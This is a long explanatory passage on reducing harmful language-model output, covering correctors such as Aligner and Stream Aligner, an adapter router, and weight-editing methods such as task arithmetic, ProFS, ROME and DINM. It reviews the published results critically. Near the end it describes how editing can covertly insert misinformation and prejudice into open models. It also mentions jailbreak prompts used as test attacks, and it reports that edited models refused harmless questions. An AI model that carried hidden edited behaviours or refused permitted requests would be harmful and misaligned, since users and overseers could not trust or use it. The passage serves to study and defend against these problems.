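Self-revision helped in seven cases out of eight. The exception was Beaver-7B, whose answers became more harmful after self-critique, although it had already been through safety training. Ji and colleagues conclude that the separate corrector is better, and in most cases it was. But the Constitutional AI prompts improved the harmlessness of Llama2-13B-Chat more than the corrector did, and self-critique improved the helpfulness of GPT-4's answers more (+26.6, against +17.5 for the corrector).

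In 2025 work described by Si and colleagues, Ding and others found that a model may recognise a request as unsafe and still answer it unsafely. Their remedy is to have the model state a judgement about the request before it answers. Self-criticism should help in such cases because the model already has the knowledge it needs, but it is of little use against harm that the model cannot recognise.

Recognizing harmful responses is still hard for small models in 2026. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, gave models with 2 to 12 billion weights a request and a response, and asked them to score the response for several kinds of harm. A 2-billion-weight model that the researchers had trained for the task beat all of them except Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma, which matched it on two of the three test sets. Adding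 an example of each harm to the prompt made most of the other models worse at the task.

These models were reading responses from existing datasets, so the result concerns their ability to recognize harm in general, not a particular difficulty with recognizing it in their own writing. Larger models should do better, since *Constitutional AI* found that the ability to identify harm improves significantly as models become more capable. Someone running a small model on her own computer therefore needs a separate corrector more than the developer of a frontier model does.

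### Training a separate corrector

Ji and colleagues built their corrector, Aligner, at Peking University. They call the model that produces the draft the upstream model. Let *x* be the question, *y<sub>o</sub>* the original draft and *y<sub>c</sub>* the corrected answer. The upstream model, with weights *θ*, writes the draft with probability *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*y<sub>o</sub>* | *x*). The corrector, with weights *φ*, turns it into the corrected answer with probability *μ<sub>φ</sub>*(*y<sub>c</sub>* | *y<sub>o</sub>*, *x*). The pair could also arrive at the same corrected answer from other drafts, so its total probability is a sum over every possible draft *y<sub>k</sub>*:

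$$\pi'(y_c\mid x)=\sum_k \mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_k,x)\,\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)\;\ge\;\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\,\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side is one term of the sum and no term is negative. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality and splits the product:

$$-\log\pi'(y_c\mid x)\;\le\;-\log\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$$

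Nothing in the last term depends on *φ*, so training the corrector cannot change it. That leaves a simple objective, averaged over the training set *M*:

$$\min_\phi\;-\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\log\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\right]$$

The corrector learns to make the recorded correction likely, given the question and the draft. Suppose the upstream model writes the threatening note with probability 0.2, and the corrector turns that note into the polite one with probability 0.5. The polite note then has a probability of at least 0.1. If all other drafts together add 0.08, its total probability is 0.18. Raising the corrector's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the minimum from 0.1 to 0.18, whatever the other drafts add.

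The corrector's training objective uses the upstream model's text but not its weights, so a developer can train the corrector on drafts from some models and attach it to others. Ji and colleagues collected drafts from open models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the drafts that did not already meet the written principles.

A corrector trained mainly on changes could easily learn to change everything. The researchers therefore first train it to copy the draft, then train it on corrections. They report that this warm-up worked best with 10,000 to 50,000 copying examples, but that the right amount is hard to determine.

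They also found a direction in the trained corrector's internal signals that controls how much it changes the draft. Pushing the signals one way produced near-copies of the draft, and pushing them the other way produced heavier rewriting. For two sample drafts, one copied and one corrected, the signals differed mainly in the early layers, so the corrector seems to set how much to change before it determines the new wording.

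### What Aligner's tests measured

One trained Aligner worked with 11 upstream models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, whose weights the researchers could not access. According to the abstract, the 7-billion-parameter version improved helpfulness by an average of 68.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. Helpfulness and harmlessness were measured on different questions.

The advertised 68.9% gain in helpfulness is the average of 82.5% on a set of emotional situations, which tests empathy, and 55.2% on a set of dialogues, which tests reasoning. Neither set was designed to provoke harmful answers. The 23.8% comes from BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of harmful or risky requests. Helpfulness improved by 21.9% on those two sets, less than a third of the advertised gain, and for removing harmful output this is the figure to compare with 23.8%.

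The word "improved" also needs care. Ji and colleagues computed

$$\omega=\frac{N_w-N_l}{N_w+N_l+N_e}\cdot 100\%$$

where *N<sub>w</sub>*, *N<sub>l</sub>* and *N<sub>e</sub>* count the corrected answers that won, lost and tied against the draft. If the judge prefers the correction in 45 cases out of 100, prefers the draft in 23 and calls 32 equal, the result is 22%. It does not mean that the answers became 22% more helpful.

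| Upstream model, with Aligner-7B | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, helpful | HarmfulQA, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6 | +25.8 | +16.3 | +28.0 |
| Claude 2 | +58.4 | +30.3 | +69.4 | +42.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9 | +47.0 | +38.2 | +70.7 |
| Vicuna-33B | +51.0 | +55.9 | −1.0 | +33.6 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +19.9 | +7.4 | −5.7 | +22.1 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.2 | +2.4 | −6.6 | +4.1 |
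| Average of all 11 | +27.6 | +21.2 | +16.1 | +26.4 |

Correction improved harmlessness most for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training. Llama2-70B-Chat, which had extensive safety training, improved little and became less helpful on HarmfulQA. When the upstream model is already safe, a corrector has fewer harmful answers to fix and more good answers that it could make worse.

The gains for GPT-4 and Claude 2, which seem to contradict this, partly reflect the way those models refused. Ji and colleagues note that GPT-4 often declined to answer directly and Aligner then added information and warnings. The average length of Claude 2's answers more than tripled after correction, from about 26 to 90. A judge may well rate an explained refusal as both more helpful and less harmful than a curt one, so a gain of 28% in harmlessness does not mean that 28% of GPT-4's drafts were harmful. Length cannot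 explain all the gains, however, because the Llama 2 chat models' answers became shorter.

The paper gives an example of a needless change. A user had built a shelf from odd parts, and Llama2-70B-Chat congratulated him and offered to help with its stability. A larger Aligner, with 13 billion weights, copied most of this reply and added a long, barely grammatical sentence about supporting people who want encouragement. The warm-up had taught the corrector to copy, but not to recognise when a reply needed no additions. On average, the changes did not lower scores on tests of ordinary ability, and scores rose slightly in programming, school subjects and mathematics.

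GPT-4 judged the results and had also written some of the corrections in the training data, so Aligner could score well by imitating GPT-4's preferences. The judging instructions also discouraged ties, which makes slight preferences count as much as large ones. Ji and colleagues partly addressed the first objection by using human raters, who broadly agreed with GPT-4. When the smallest Aligner revised GPT-4's drafts, for example, the gain in harmlessness was 29.2% according to GPT-4 and 25.4% according to the human raters. In one check, however, annotators reviewed GPT-4's verdict after GPT-4 had given its reasoning, which probably made them more inclined to agree.

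Rewriting also delays the answer. Aligner takes about as long to run as a chat model of its own size, which adds modestly to the work of a model with 70 billion weights but roughly doubles it for one with 7 billion. In either case, the user sees nothing until the model has finished its draft and Aligner has started revising it.

A developer who controls the weights can avoid rewriting each answer by training the upstream model on corrected answers, as Anthropic did with its revisions. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on answers that Aligner had corrected, the new model beat the original by 63.7% in harmlessness and 14.0% in helpfulness. When they instead used pairs of original and corrected answers for reinforcement learning, with the corrected answer as the preferred one, harmlessness rose about as much but helpfulness scored −38.9%, because the model had learned to give cautious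 answers with little content. OpenAI's "safe-completions" training also aims to produce a safe and useful answer at the first attempt. Customers who rent a model and cannot fine-tune it cannot use any of these methods.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortened the wait by correcting each sentence as it appears. After the upstream model writes a sentence, the corrector reads it with the question and the answer so far, then either copies or rewrites it. The program adds the result to the answer, and the upstream model continues from there. The researchers trained the corrector on sentences that larger models had revised under the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good."

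The user can start reading after one corrected sentence, whereas with Aligner the first token took ten times as long to appear. The upstream model also continues from the corrected text, so a mistake is less likely to spread through the rest of the answer. This also helps with reasoning. A corrector with 8 billion weights raised the mathematics accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 points.

The drawback of showing sentences early is that the program can't take them back. Suppose the threat to the neighbour is spread over two sentences: "I know which car is yours. Tyres are expensive." The first is harmless on its own, so the corrector could reasonably let it through. By the time the second makes the threat clear, the user has already read the first. Aligner would process both sentences before showing either.

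The evidence on safety is also weaker than the abstract suggests. It reports that a corrector with only 2 billion weights improved Llama2-70B-Chat by 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, on the same wins-minus-losses scale. Both figures come from round 7, that is, after seven cycles of writing and correcting. Other rounds look quite different:

| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
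| 1 | +63.2 | −29.2 |
| 3 | +76.1 | +9.7 |
| 4 | +73.4 | −23.1 |
| 6 | +51.0 | −12.0 |
| 7 | +41.2 | +36.0 |
| 10 | +9.9 | +22.2 |

Harmlessness was negative in every round from 0 to 6 except the third. Round 7 had the best harmlessness score, 48 points above round 6, and its helpfulness score was still respectable. With 700 test prompts, chance alone would rarely change the score by more than about ten points, so either the researchers graded far fewer answers or the judge, again GPT-4, was erratic. Lou and colleagues blame unstable evaluation. They also say that answers became too wordy in later rounds, which fits the fall in helpfulness.

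Lou and colleagues' comparison of Stream Aligner with Aligner has another problem. They report scores of 21.3% and 7.2% for the 7-billion-weight version of Aligner with the same upstream model. Ji and colleagues report the same two numbers for the 2-billion-weight version on HarmfulQA, which Lou and colleagues do not list among their test data. The two systems were therefore probably not answering the same questions. Stream Aligner's faster first token is a convincing advantage, but its advantage in safety remains unproven.

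### A router and six adapters

Campbell and colleagues, at IBM and the University of California, Santa Cruz, reduced the delay in another way. When a model reads a conversation, it computes intermediate results for every token and keeps them in a cache, so it does not have to process the whole text again for each new token. A separate corrector cannot use this cache and has to process the conversation from the beginning. An ordinary LoRA adapter must do the same, because it changes the weights that apply to every token.

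Their system uses a variant called Activated LoRA, which alters the weights only for tokens that come after a special marker in the text. The cached results for everything before the marker remain valid. Checking and correcting an answer then works as follows:

1. The base model writes a draft.
2. A marker switches on the router, an adapter that assigns the draft to one of six kinds of harm or to none.
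3. If the router finds no harm, the user gets the draft.
4. Otherwise, the program replaces the router's marker with that of the matching adapter, which writes the corrected answer.

The six adapters deal with violence, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour and harm in general. A developer can add or remove one by retraining only the router, and adapters from two developers could work together on the same base model.

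The router reached an F1 score above 80% on all three test sets. F1 combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of real cases that it catches, and 80% suggests that roughly one draft in five was misrouted. The correct labels came from Granite Guardian, IBM's own harm classifier, so the score measures agreement with that classifier, including its mistakes. The researchers built their examples from responses that the original datasets marked as unsafe, so the tests give little evidence of how often the router would send a good answer to be corrected.

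To grade the corrections, Campbell and colleagues asked other models to choose between the original response and the corrected one. They did the same for Granite, the base model, when they simply prompted it to remove the harm. These are the win rates for the version with 2 billion weights on SafeRLHF, one of the test sets, with a Llama model as the judge:

| Harm | Granite, prompted only | Single adapter | Router and adapters |
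|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Profanity | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Sexual content | 93% | 93% | 76% |
| Social bias | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Unethical behaviour | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| Violence | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Training the adapters barely improved the results on this test, because the untrained model could already repair a response when asked. Adding the router made the results worse in five of the six categories, probably because it sometimes chose the wrong adapter or none. Routing was also the weak point of SERAC, the system of stored corrections. The second judge did not score the full system above the prompted model in any category either, although the gap was smaller on another test set, HarmfulQA.

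High win rates are also easy to get when corrected answers are compared with harmful ones. A flat refusal might win just as often. The judges assessed one kind of harm at a time, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected answer may no longer be relevant to the request. Ji and colleagues did grade helpfulness separately.

The argument for the system therefore depends on its speed. The researchers simulated five-turn conversations on a consumer graphics card, running the router and a corrector after every turn and adding the corrected answer to the conversation. The wait for the first token grew as the conversation got longer with ordinary LoRA adapters, but stayed constant with Activated LoRA. They expect their system to be 7 to 20 times faster, but that estimate comes from earlier work on Activated LoRA. The experiment measured only time, so it is still unknown whether corrections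 keep working when a user presses for a harmful answer over several turns.

The router also picks only one harm per answer. If the note to the neighbour contained both a threat and an ethnic slur, the violence adapter might remove the threat and leave the slur. The system loses much of rewriting's appeal, because reusing the cache requires adapters that belong to the model that wrote the draft, and installing them requires access to that model's weights. A company that rents a closed model through an API could use this corrector only if the developer offered it as a service.

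## Editing the weights

An engineer edits the weights once, whereas a corrector has to repair the same fault every time it recurs. The edit adds no extra step when the model answers. Anyone who downloads the edited model also gets the correction, even without knowing about it, but they would have to install a corrector themselves.

An edit may also need very little data. Preference training often uses thousands of comparisons between answers, but one editing method can lower toxicity with five pairs of sentences, and another needs only one harmful request.

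The hard part is deciding which of several billion weights to change, and by how much. The methods differ mainly in how they make that choice.

### Subtracting a toxic model

The simplest method makes a copy of the model worse in order to find out how to make the original better. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a copy on toxic text and subtracted the original weights from the copy's weights:

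$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here *θ*<sub>pre</sub> is the original set of weights and *θ*<sub>ft</sub> the set after toxic fine-tuning. The difference, *τ*, is the task vector, which records how far and in which direction each weight moved. Adding it to the original model gives the toxic copy. To get a less toxic model, the engineer subtracts a multiple of it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\lambda\tau$$

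The number *λ* sets the size of the change, and the engineer chooses it by testing several values on held-out data.

If a model has only two weights, 0.50 and 1.20, and toxic training changes them to 0.90 and 1.10, the task vector is (0.40, −0.10). With *λ* = 0.5, the edit subtracts half of this vector from the original weights, so the first becomes 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 and the second 1.20 + 0.05 = 1.25. Each weight moves in the opposite direction to the change made by toxic training.

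Ilharco and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Large, using online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. They used the classifier Detoxify to score 1,000 outputs from each version of the model. To check for damage, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
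| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random change of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtraction reduced the number of toxic outputs from 48 to 8 in 1,000, with little increase in perplexity. The random change had no effect, so the improvement did not come from just disturbing the weights. The model in the last row is an extreme case of degeneration. It produced no output that counted as toxic, but it could no longer predict ordinary text. Its average toxicity score rose from 0.06 to 0.45, perhaps because the classifier was scoring nonsense.

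### Keeping the grammar

A model trained on toxic comments also gets practice in writing sentences and responding to a topic, so subtracting the whole task vector removes some of that ability too. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) show this in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, using adapters on LLaMA-7B. They trained an "expert" adapter on ordinary instructions and an "anti-expert" on bad answers, then subtracted *λ* times the anti-expert from the expert. With an anti-expert trained on false answers and *λ* = 0.6, the model answered that a tortoise is faster than a hare, then repeated several times that the tortoise's strong shell protects it from harm. At *λ* = 1, the text was unreadable.

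Their alternative, Ext-Sub, first removes what the two adapters have in common. It treats each row of an adapter's grid of weights as an arrow, **v**<sup>+</sup> for the expert and **v**<sup>−</sup> for the anti-expert, and finds the direction **g** halfway between them:

$$\mathbf g=\frac{\mathbf v^+}{|\mathbf v^+|}+\frac{\mathbf v^-}{|\mathbf v^-|}$$

$$\operatorname{Ext}(\mathbf v^-)=\mathbf v^--\left(\mathbf v^-\cdot\frac{\mathbf g}{|\mathbf g|}\right)\frac{\mathbf g}{|\mathbf g|}$$

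$$\mathbf v'=\mathbf v^+-\lambda\operatorname{Ext}(\mathbf v^-)$$

The method treats the part of the anti-expert that lies along **g** as general language ability and subtracts only the remainder, Ext(**v**<sup>−</sup>), which it treats as the fault. For example, suppose the expert's row is (4, 3) and the anti-expert's is (3, 4). Plain subtraction with *λ* = 1 gives (1, −1), which keeps almost nothing of the expert. The halfway direction treats both numbers equally, so the part of the anti-expert along **g** is (3.5, 3.5) and the remainder is (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting only the remainder gives (4.5, 2.5), which is still close to the expert.

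Hu and colleagues tested the method on 200 instructions, half of them toxic. With one expert adapter, 12.5% of the original answers were toxic. Plain subtraction lowered this to 10% and Ext-Sub to 6%, each with its best value of *λ*. With another expert, the figure rose from 14.5% to 16% after plain subtraction but fell to 10.5% after Ext-Sub. These results are promising but imprecise, because on 200 instructions a fall from 12.5% to 6% means 12 toxic answers instead of 25. The method also depends on the assumption that whatever two adapters share is useful and whatever distinguishes them is the fault, so the anti-expert's style or usual topics would count as part of the fault too.

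Later work supports the general idea. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain task vectors could not effectively reduce toxicity in Llama 2 7B without harming its performance on other tasks. The researchers compared the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels, and removed the parts it shared with them. Subtracting only what remained reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy in reasoning and general knowledge. The success of plain subtraction on GPT-2 in 2022 therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it works on larger models.

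### Projecting out a direction

It is also possible to look for toxicity in the signals that pass through a model instead of training a toxic copy. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which passes each token's signals through two grids of weights. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, edit the second grid with a method called ProFS. It starts with matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and works layer by layer:

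1. The program records the model's signals for every sentence and subtracts the non-toxic set from the toxic set. It then removes the component of these differences that lies along the average non-toxic signal, which mostly represents commas, short function words and other very common tokens.
2. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the directions **v**<sub>1</sub>, **v**<sub>2</sub> and so on that account for most of the remaining difference. The program keeps the top *k*.
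3. It removes those directions from the grid of weights *W*, so that the grid can no longer write anything along them:

$$W_{\text{edited}}=\left(I-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf v_i\mathbf v_i^{\top}\right)W$$

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the toxic direction is (0.6, 0.8) and one column of the weights is (2, 1). The column extends 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units in the toxic direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the toxic direction and so contributes nothing to it.

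Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. On GPT-2 Medium, the average toxicity score fell from 48.0 to 26.8 with ProFS and to 36.3 with DPO, although ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO 2,000. However, ProFS made the model somewhat worse at predicting text, raising perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO hardly changed it. ProFS reduced toxicity greatly with only 50 pairs and measurably with 5.

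ProFS also tolerates mislabelled data. Its results barely changed when the toxic and non-toxic labels were swapped in half of the pairs, because a swap reverses the vector between the two examples but leaves it on the same line. The method therefore works without identifying which end of the line is toxic. It removes the distinction altogether and cannot push the model towards politeness.

The step that protects common words was essential. Without it, the toxicity score fell to 9.9, far below the other results, but perplexity reached 95 and the model continued "Bloody Sunday" with fragments of computer code. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are very sensitive to which directions they remove. In one layer of GPT-2, the top two directions corresponded to swearwords and insults, but the next two to disclaimers and to words such as "nation", "continent" and "empire". Removing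 all four would presumably have impaired the model's ability to write about politics.

Those swearwords also show what counts as toxicity in this method. The threat about the neighbour's tyres contains none, so removing the directions that ProFS found in GPT-2 would probably not prevent it. With different sentence pairs, ProFS might find a direction for threats, if the model has one. ProFS did work on broader preferences. On Mistral 7B, a judge preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO.

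### Removing behaviour or replacing it

Subtraction and projection make certain outputs less likely without specifying what the model should write instead. Hu and colleagues therefore call their method unlearning, or making a trained model lose a skill or piece of knowledge, and use "model editing" to mean correcting single mistakes. Ilharco and colleagues define editing more broadly, as any change made after pretraining, and treat forgetting as one use of it. In their clearest example of forgetting, subtracting task vectors for skills such as recognising traffic signs lowered an image model's average accuracy on those skills from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on a general image test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

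The two goals need different tests. Unlearning would succeed if the model could no longer write a threat, even for the villain of a crime novel. An edit to the neighbour note would succeed if the model wrote "I will write to the landlord" where it used to mention tyres, but could still write the villain's threats. Editing is the narrower goal, and it requires a way to write something new into the weights.

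### Rewriting a fact

Researchers first developed precise edits for replacing facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the signals for "Space Needle", which usually made the model answer wrongly, then restored the original signals one place at a time to see which restoration brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, one important place was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where the feed-forward part contributed most of the effect.

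They concluded that the second grid in the feed-forward part works like a store of keys and values. The key **k** is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and multiplying it by the grid *W* gives a value **v**, which represents what the model knows about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), takes three steps:

1. It averages the signals for "Space Needle" over a set of short random contexts. This gives the key **k**<sub>*</sub>.
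2. It searches for a value **v**<sub>*</sub> that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible about what sort of thing the Space Needle is.
3. It changes the grid so that the key leads to the new value:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{\left(\mathbf v_*-W\mathbf k_*\right)\left(C^{-1}\mathbf k_*\right)^{\top}}{\left(C^{-1}\mathbf k_*\right)^{\top}\mathbf k_*}$$

**v**<sub>*</sub> − *W***k**<sub>*</sub> is the difference between the value the engineer wants and the one the grid gives now. The grid *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that usually reach this layer and helps to keep their values from changing. Multiplying the new grid by **k**<sub>*</sub> cancels the fraction's denominator and gives exactly **v**<sub>*</sub>.

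Other keys receive a share of the change that depends on how much they resemble **k**<sub>*</sub>. In a simplified case where *C* has no effect and **k**<sub>*</sub> is (1, 0), the key (0, 1) receives none of the change and the key (0.1, 1) receives a tenth of it. The update is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row. On a test of 10,000 factual statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

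A later method called MEMIT inserts many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, collect the new keys in a grid *K*<sub>1</sub> and the values they should lead to in a grid *M*<sub>1</sub>, then compute one change for all of them:

$$\Delta=\left(M_1-W_0K_1\right)K_1^{\top}\left(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> is the original grid and *C*<sub>0</sub> represents the facts it already holds. A larger *C*<sub>0</sub> makes the change smaller, which protects old facts better but stores new ones less accurately. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to give exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT accepts small errors so that it can handle a whole batch.

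After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left 21.0% of the edits working and reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT also starts to affect other facts when it is used to make edits one by one.

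Both methods need a subject to serve as the key. An edit about the Space Needle has a named subject and a single answer to change. A threat can concern tyres, windows or a cat, and often, as in the neighbour note, it comes from the relation between two sentences that are harmless on their own. Using "tyres" as the key would change what the model writes about tyres, including advice on when to replace them. Even if an engineer entered thousands of separate edits, the model could still write threats about subjects they didn't cover.

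*CounterMoral* (2026), which tests editing methods on moral judgements, adapts ROME so that the key is the last token of the phrase describing an action. That gives a moral judgement something like a subject, but each edit still concerns one action. A jailbreak prompt, a long text designed to get round a model's safeguards, may contain no single phrase that an engineer could use this way.

### Editing one layer from one example

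*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for such prompts called Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), named after the practice of monitoring a patient's nerves during surgery. It requires one harmful request *X*, an unsafe answer and a safe one.

DINM first runs both answers through the model and compares its internal signals, *h*, at every layer ℓ. It picks the layer where they are furthest apart:

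$$\ell_{\text{toxic}}=\arg\max_{\ell}\left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}}-h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\right\rVert_2$$

If the distances at three layers were 2, 9 and 5, it would pick the middle one. No subject is necessary, because the comparison uses the whole of both answers. DINM then freezes every weight except the second feed-forward grid of the chosen layer and trains that grid for a few steps. The training minimises the sum of two quantities:

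$$\mathcal L=c\cdot\underbrace{\left(-\log P_{\text{new}}(Y_{\text{safe}}\mid X,S)\right)}_{\text{give the safe answer}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid q,S)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid q,S)\right)}_{\text{leave other answers alone}}$$

The left-hand part shrinks as the safe answer *Y*<sub>safe</sub> becomes more probable. The right-hand part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how much the edited model's output probabilities for an ordinary question *q* differ from the original model's. It is zero if they are identical. The number *c* balances the two parts.

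The remaining symbol, *S*, is a sentence that the program adds to the end of every user's request. It begins "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer." This weakens the claim that copying the weights also copies the edit, because someone who downloads a model edited with DINM gets the full benefit only if their software adds the same sentence.

### How far one edit reaches

To test the method, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, and the researchers combined them with 48 attack prompts, most of them collected from websites and earlier papers. They edited a model using one combination, then tested it on that combination and on four kinds of variation. A classifier that they had trained for the purpose, with an accuracy of about 97%, graded the answers. The figures are percentages of safe answers:

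| Test request | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | After DINM | Mistral 7B, before | After DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question and attack as the edit | 44.44 | 96.02 | 41.33 | 95.41 |
| Question without any attack | 84.30 | 95.58 | 50.00 | 99.19 |
| Same question, new attack | 22.00 | 77.28 | 47.22 | 95.00 |
| New question, same attack | 46.59 | 96.55 | 43.26 | 99.56 |
| New question and new attack | 21.15 | 77.54 | 48.70 | 93.59 |
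| Average of the four variations | 43.51 | 86.74 | 47.30 | 96.84 |

These results are striking for an edit based on one example. An edit for one category of harm, such as offensive content, also helped with others, such as physical harm. The edit protected Llama 2 much better against new questions than against new attacks, while Mistral showed hardly any gap. The Llama 2 result suggests the edit partly trained the model to detect the wording of one attack, which is less useful against people who keep inventing new ones.

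Older methods did worse. Ext-Sub averaged 58.92% on Llama 2 and 53.12% on Mistral, and it made Mistral less safe against new attacks. On a separate test set, DINM also beat DPO, 92.2% to 84.2% on Llama 2 and 97.1% to 93.7% on Mistral.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of DINM to see which mattered. These averages also include the request used for the edit, so they differ slightly from the ones above. The first row is calculated from the paper's figures for the unedited models.

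| Version | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| Added sentence only, no edit | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Edit only, no added sentence | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Sentence, with an edit to a random layer | 80.3% | 67.9% |
| Everything except the protective constraint | 90.0% | 97.4% |
| Complete DINM | 88.6% | 96.6% |

The added sentence alone, with no change to the weights, achieved about half of the total improvement. The edit alone achieved more, but comparing the complete method with an unedited model that lacks the sentence exaggerates how much the edit adds. Choosing the right layer mattered a great deal on Mistral, where editing a random layer was worse than not editing at all, but it mattered less on Llama 2. The constraint meant to protect other behaviour made little difference to safety. Removing it slightly lowered the average general-ability score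 on Mistral and slightly raised it on Llama 2.

### Side effects

Wang and colleagues describe the harm to general ability as "relatively minor". DINM lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 55.2% to 53.4% on Llama 2 and from 51.2% to 47.5% on Mistral. Scores for summarising articles fell from 22.3 to 20.2 on Llama 2 and from 16.4 to 13.0 on Mistral. On the separate test set, Mistral's TriviaQA accuracy fell to 42.9% after DINM and to 6.1% after DPO, so the harm from DINM was minor by comparison. It looks larger compared with a simpler method that fine-tunes one layer, which reached an average defence of 74.0% on Llama 2 with no loss on either task.

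Along with the losses, edited models refused harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, they usually apologised and said that they had no opinions. GPT-4 wrote the safe answers in SafeEdit under instructions to begin with an apology and a refusal, then give a reason. DINM therefore teaches a model to refuse, rather than to write the neighbour note without its last sentence. A model that learns this from a single example can easily apply it too widely.

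TriviaQA is also a poor test for this fault, because most trivia questions look nothing like harmful requests. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, found that DINM drastically changed Llama models' answers to harmless instructions. Edited models also tended to repeat themselves, and Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in their robustness study of DINM that safety classifiers often rate such text as safe. Some of the safe answers in the table may therefore not be useful.

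### The same tools can insert harm

Weight editing can also make a model more harmful. ROME can store a false claim as easily as a true one, and a toxic task vector can be added as easily as it can be subtracted. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, used editing methods to put misinformation and prejudice into five open models. False claims that most people can understand, such as one about what vaccines contain, were generally easier to insert than obscure technical ones.

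They also found that inserting one prejudiced sentence about women could make a model more biased in its answers to unrelated questions, including questions about race. DINM depends on a similar effect, since a single example changes the model's behaviour on requests not included in that example. Because the effects of inserting a refusal can spread this way, there is little reason to assume that those of a hostile edit will stay contained.

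A single edit is hard to detect because it barely affects the general knowledge and reasoning that the usual tests measure. Chen and colleagues also found it hard to distinguish edited models from unedited ones, or well-meant edits from malicious ones. This matters most for open models, which anyone can download, alter and republish under a similar name. The owner of a revision engine can open the file and find the entry that recommends threatening the neighbour, but an edited layer contains only numbers, so someone who downloads the model has to trust whoever changed them.

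## Filtering instead of revising

Stored corrections, correctors and weight edits all start with a model that has already learned to write the harmful text, and any of them can miss a case. Advocates of filtering want to avoid relying on such fixes. A model trained on data that doesn't describe a dangerous technique cannot easily explain it, however someone words the request. Filtering the model's answers avoids the risk of a bad rewrite, because the program withholds a harmful answer instead of revising it.

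The case for filtering is strongest where a single failure could be a disaster. A corrector that misses one threatening note in twenty is still useful, but with the same miss rate, someone seeking help with a weapon could keep asking until a harmful answer got through. Most recent research on filtering therefore concerns biology, chemistry and cyberattacks rather than insults.

### Filtering the training data

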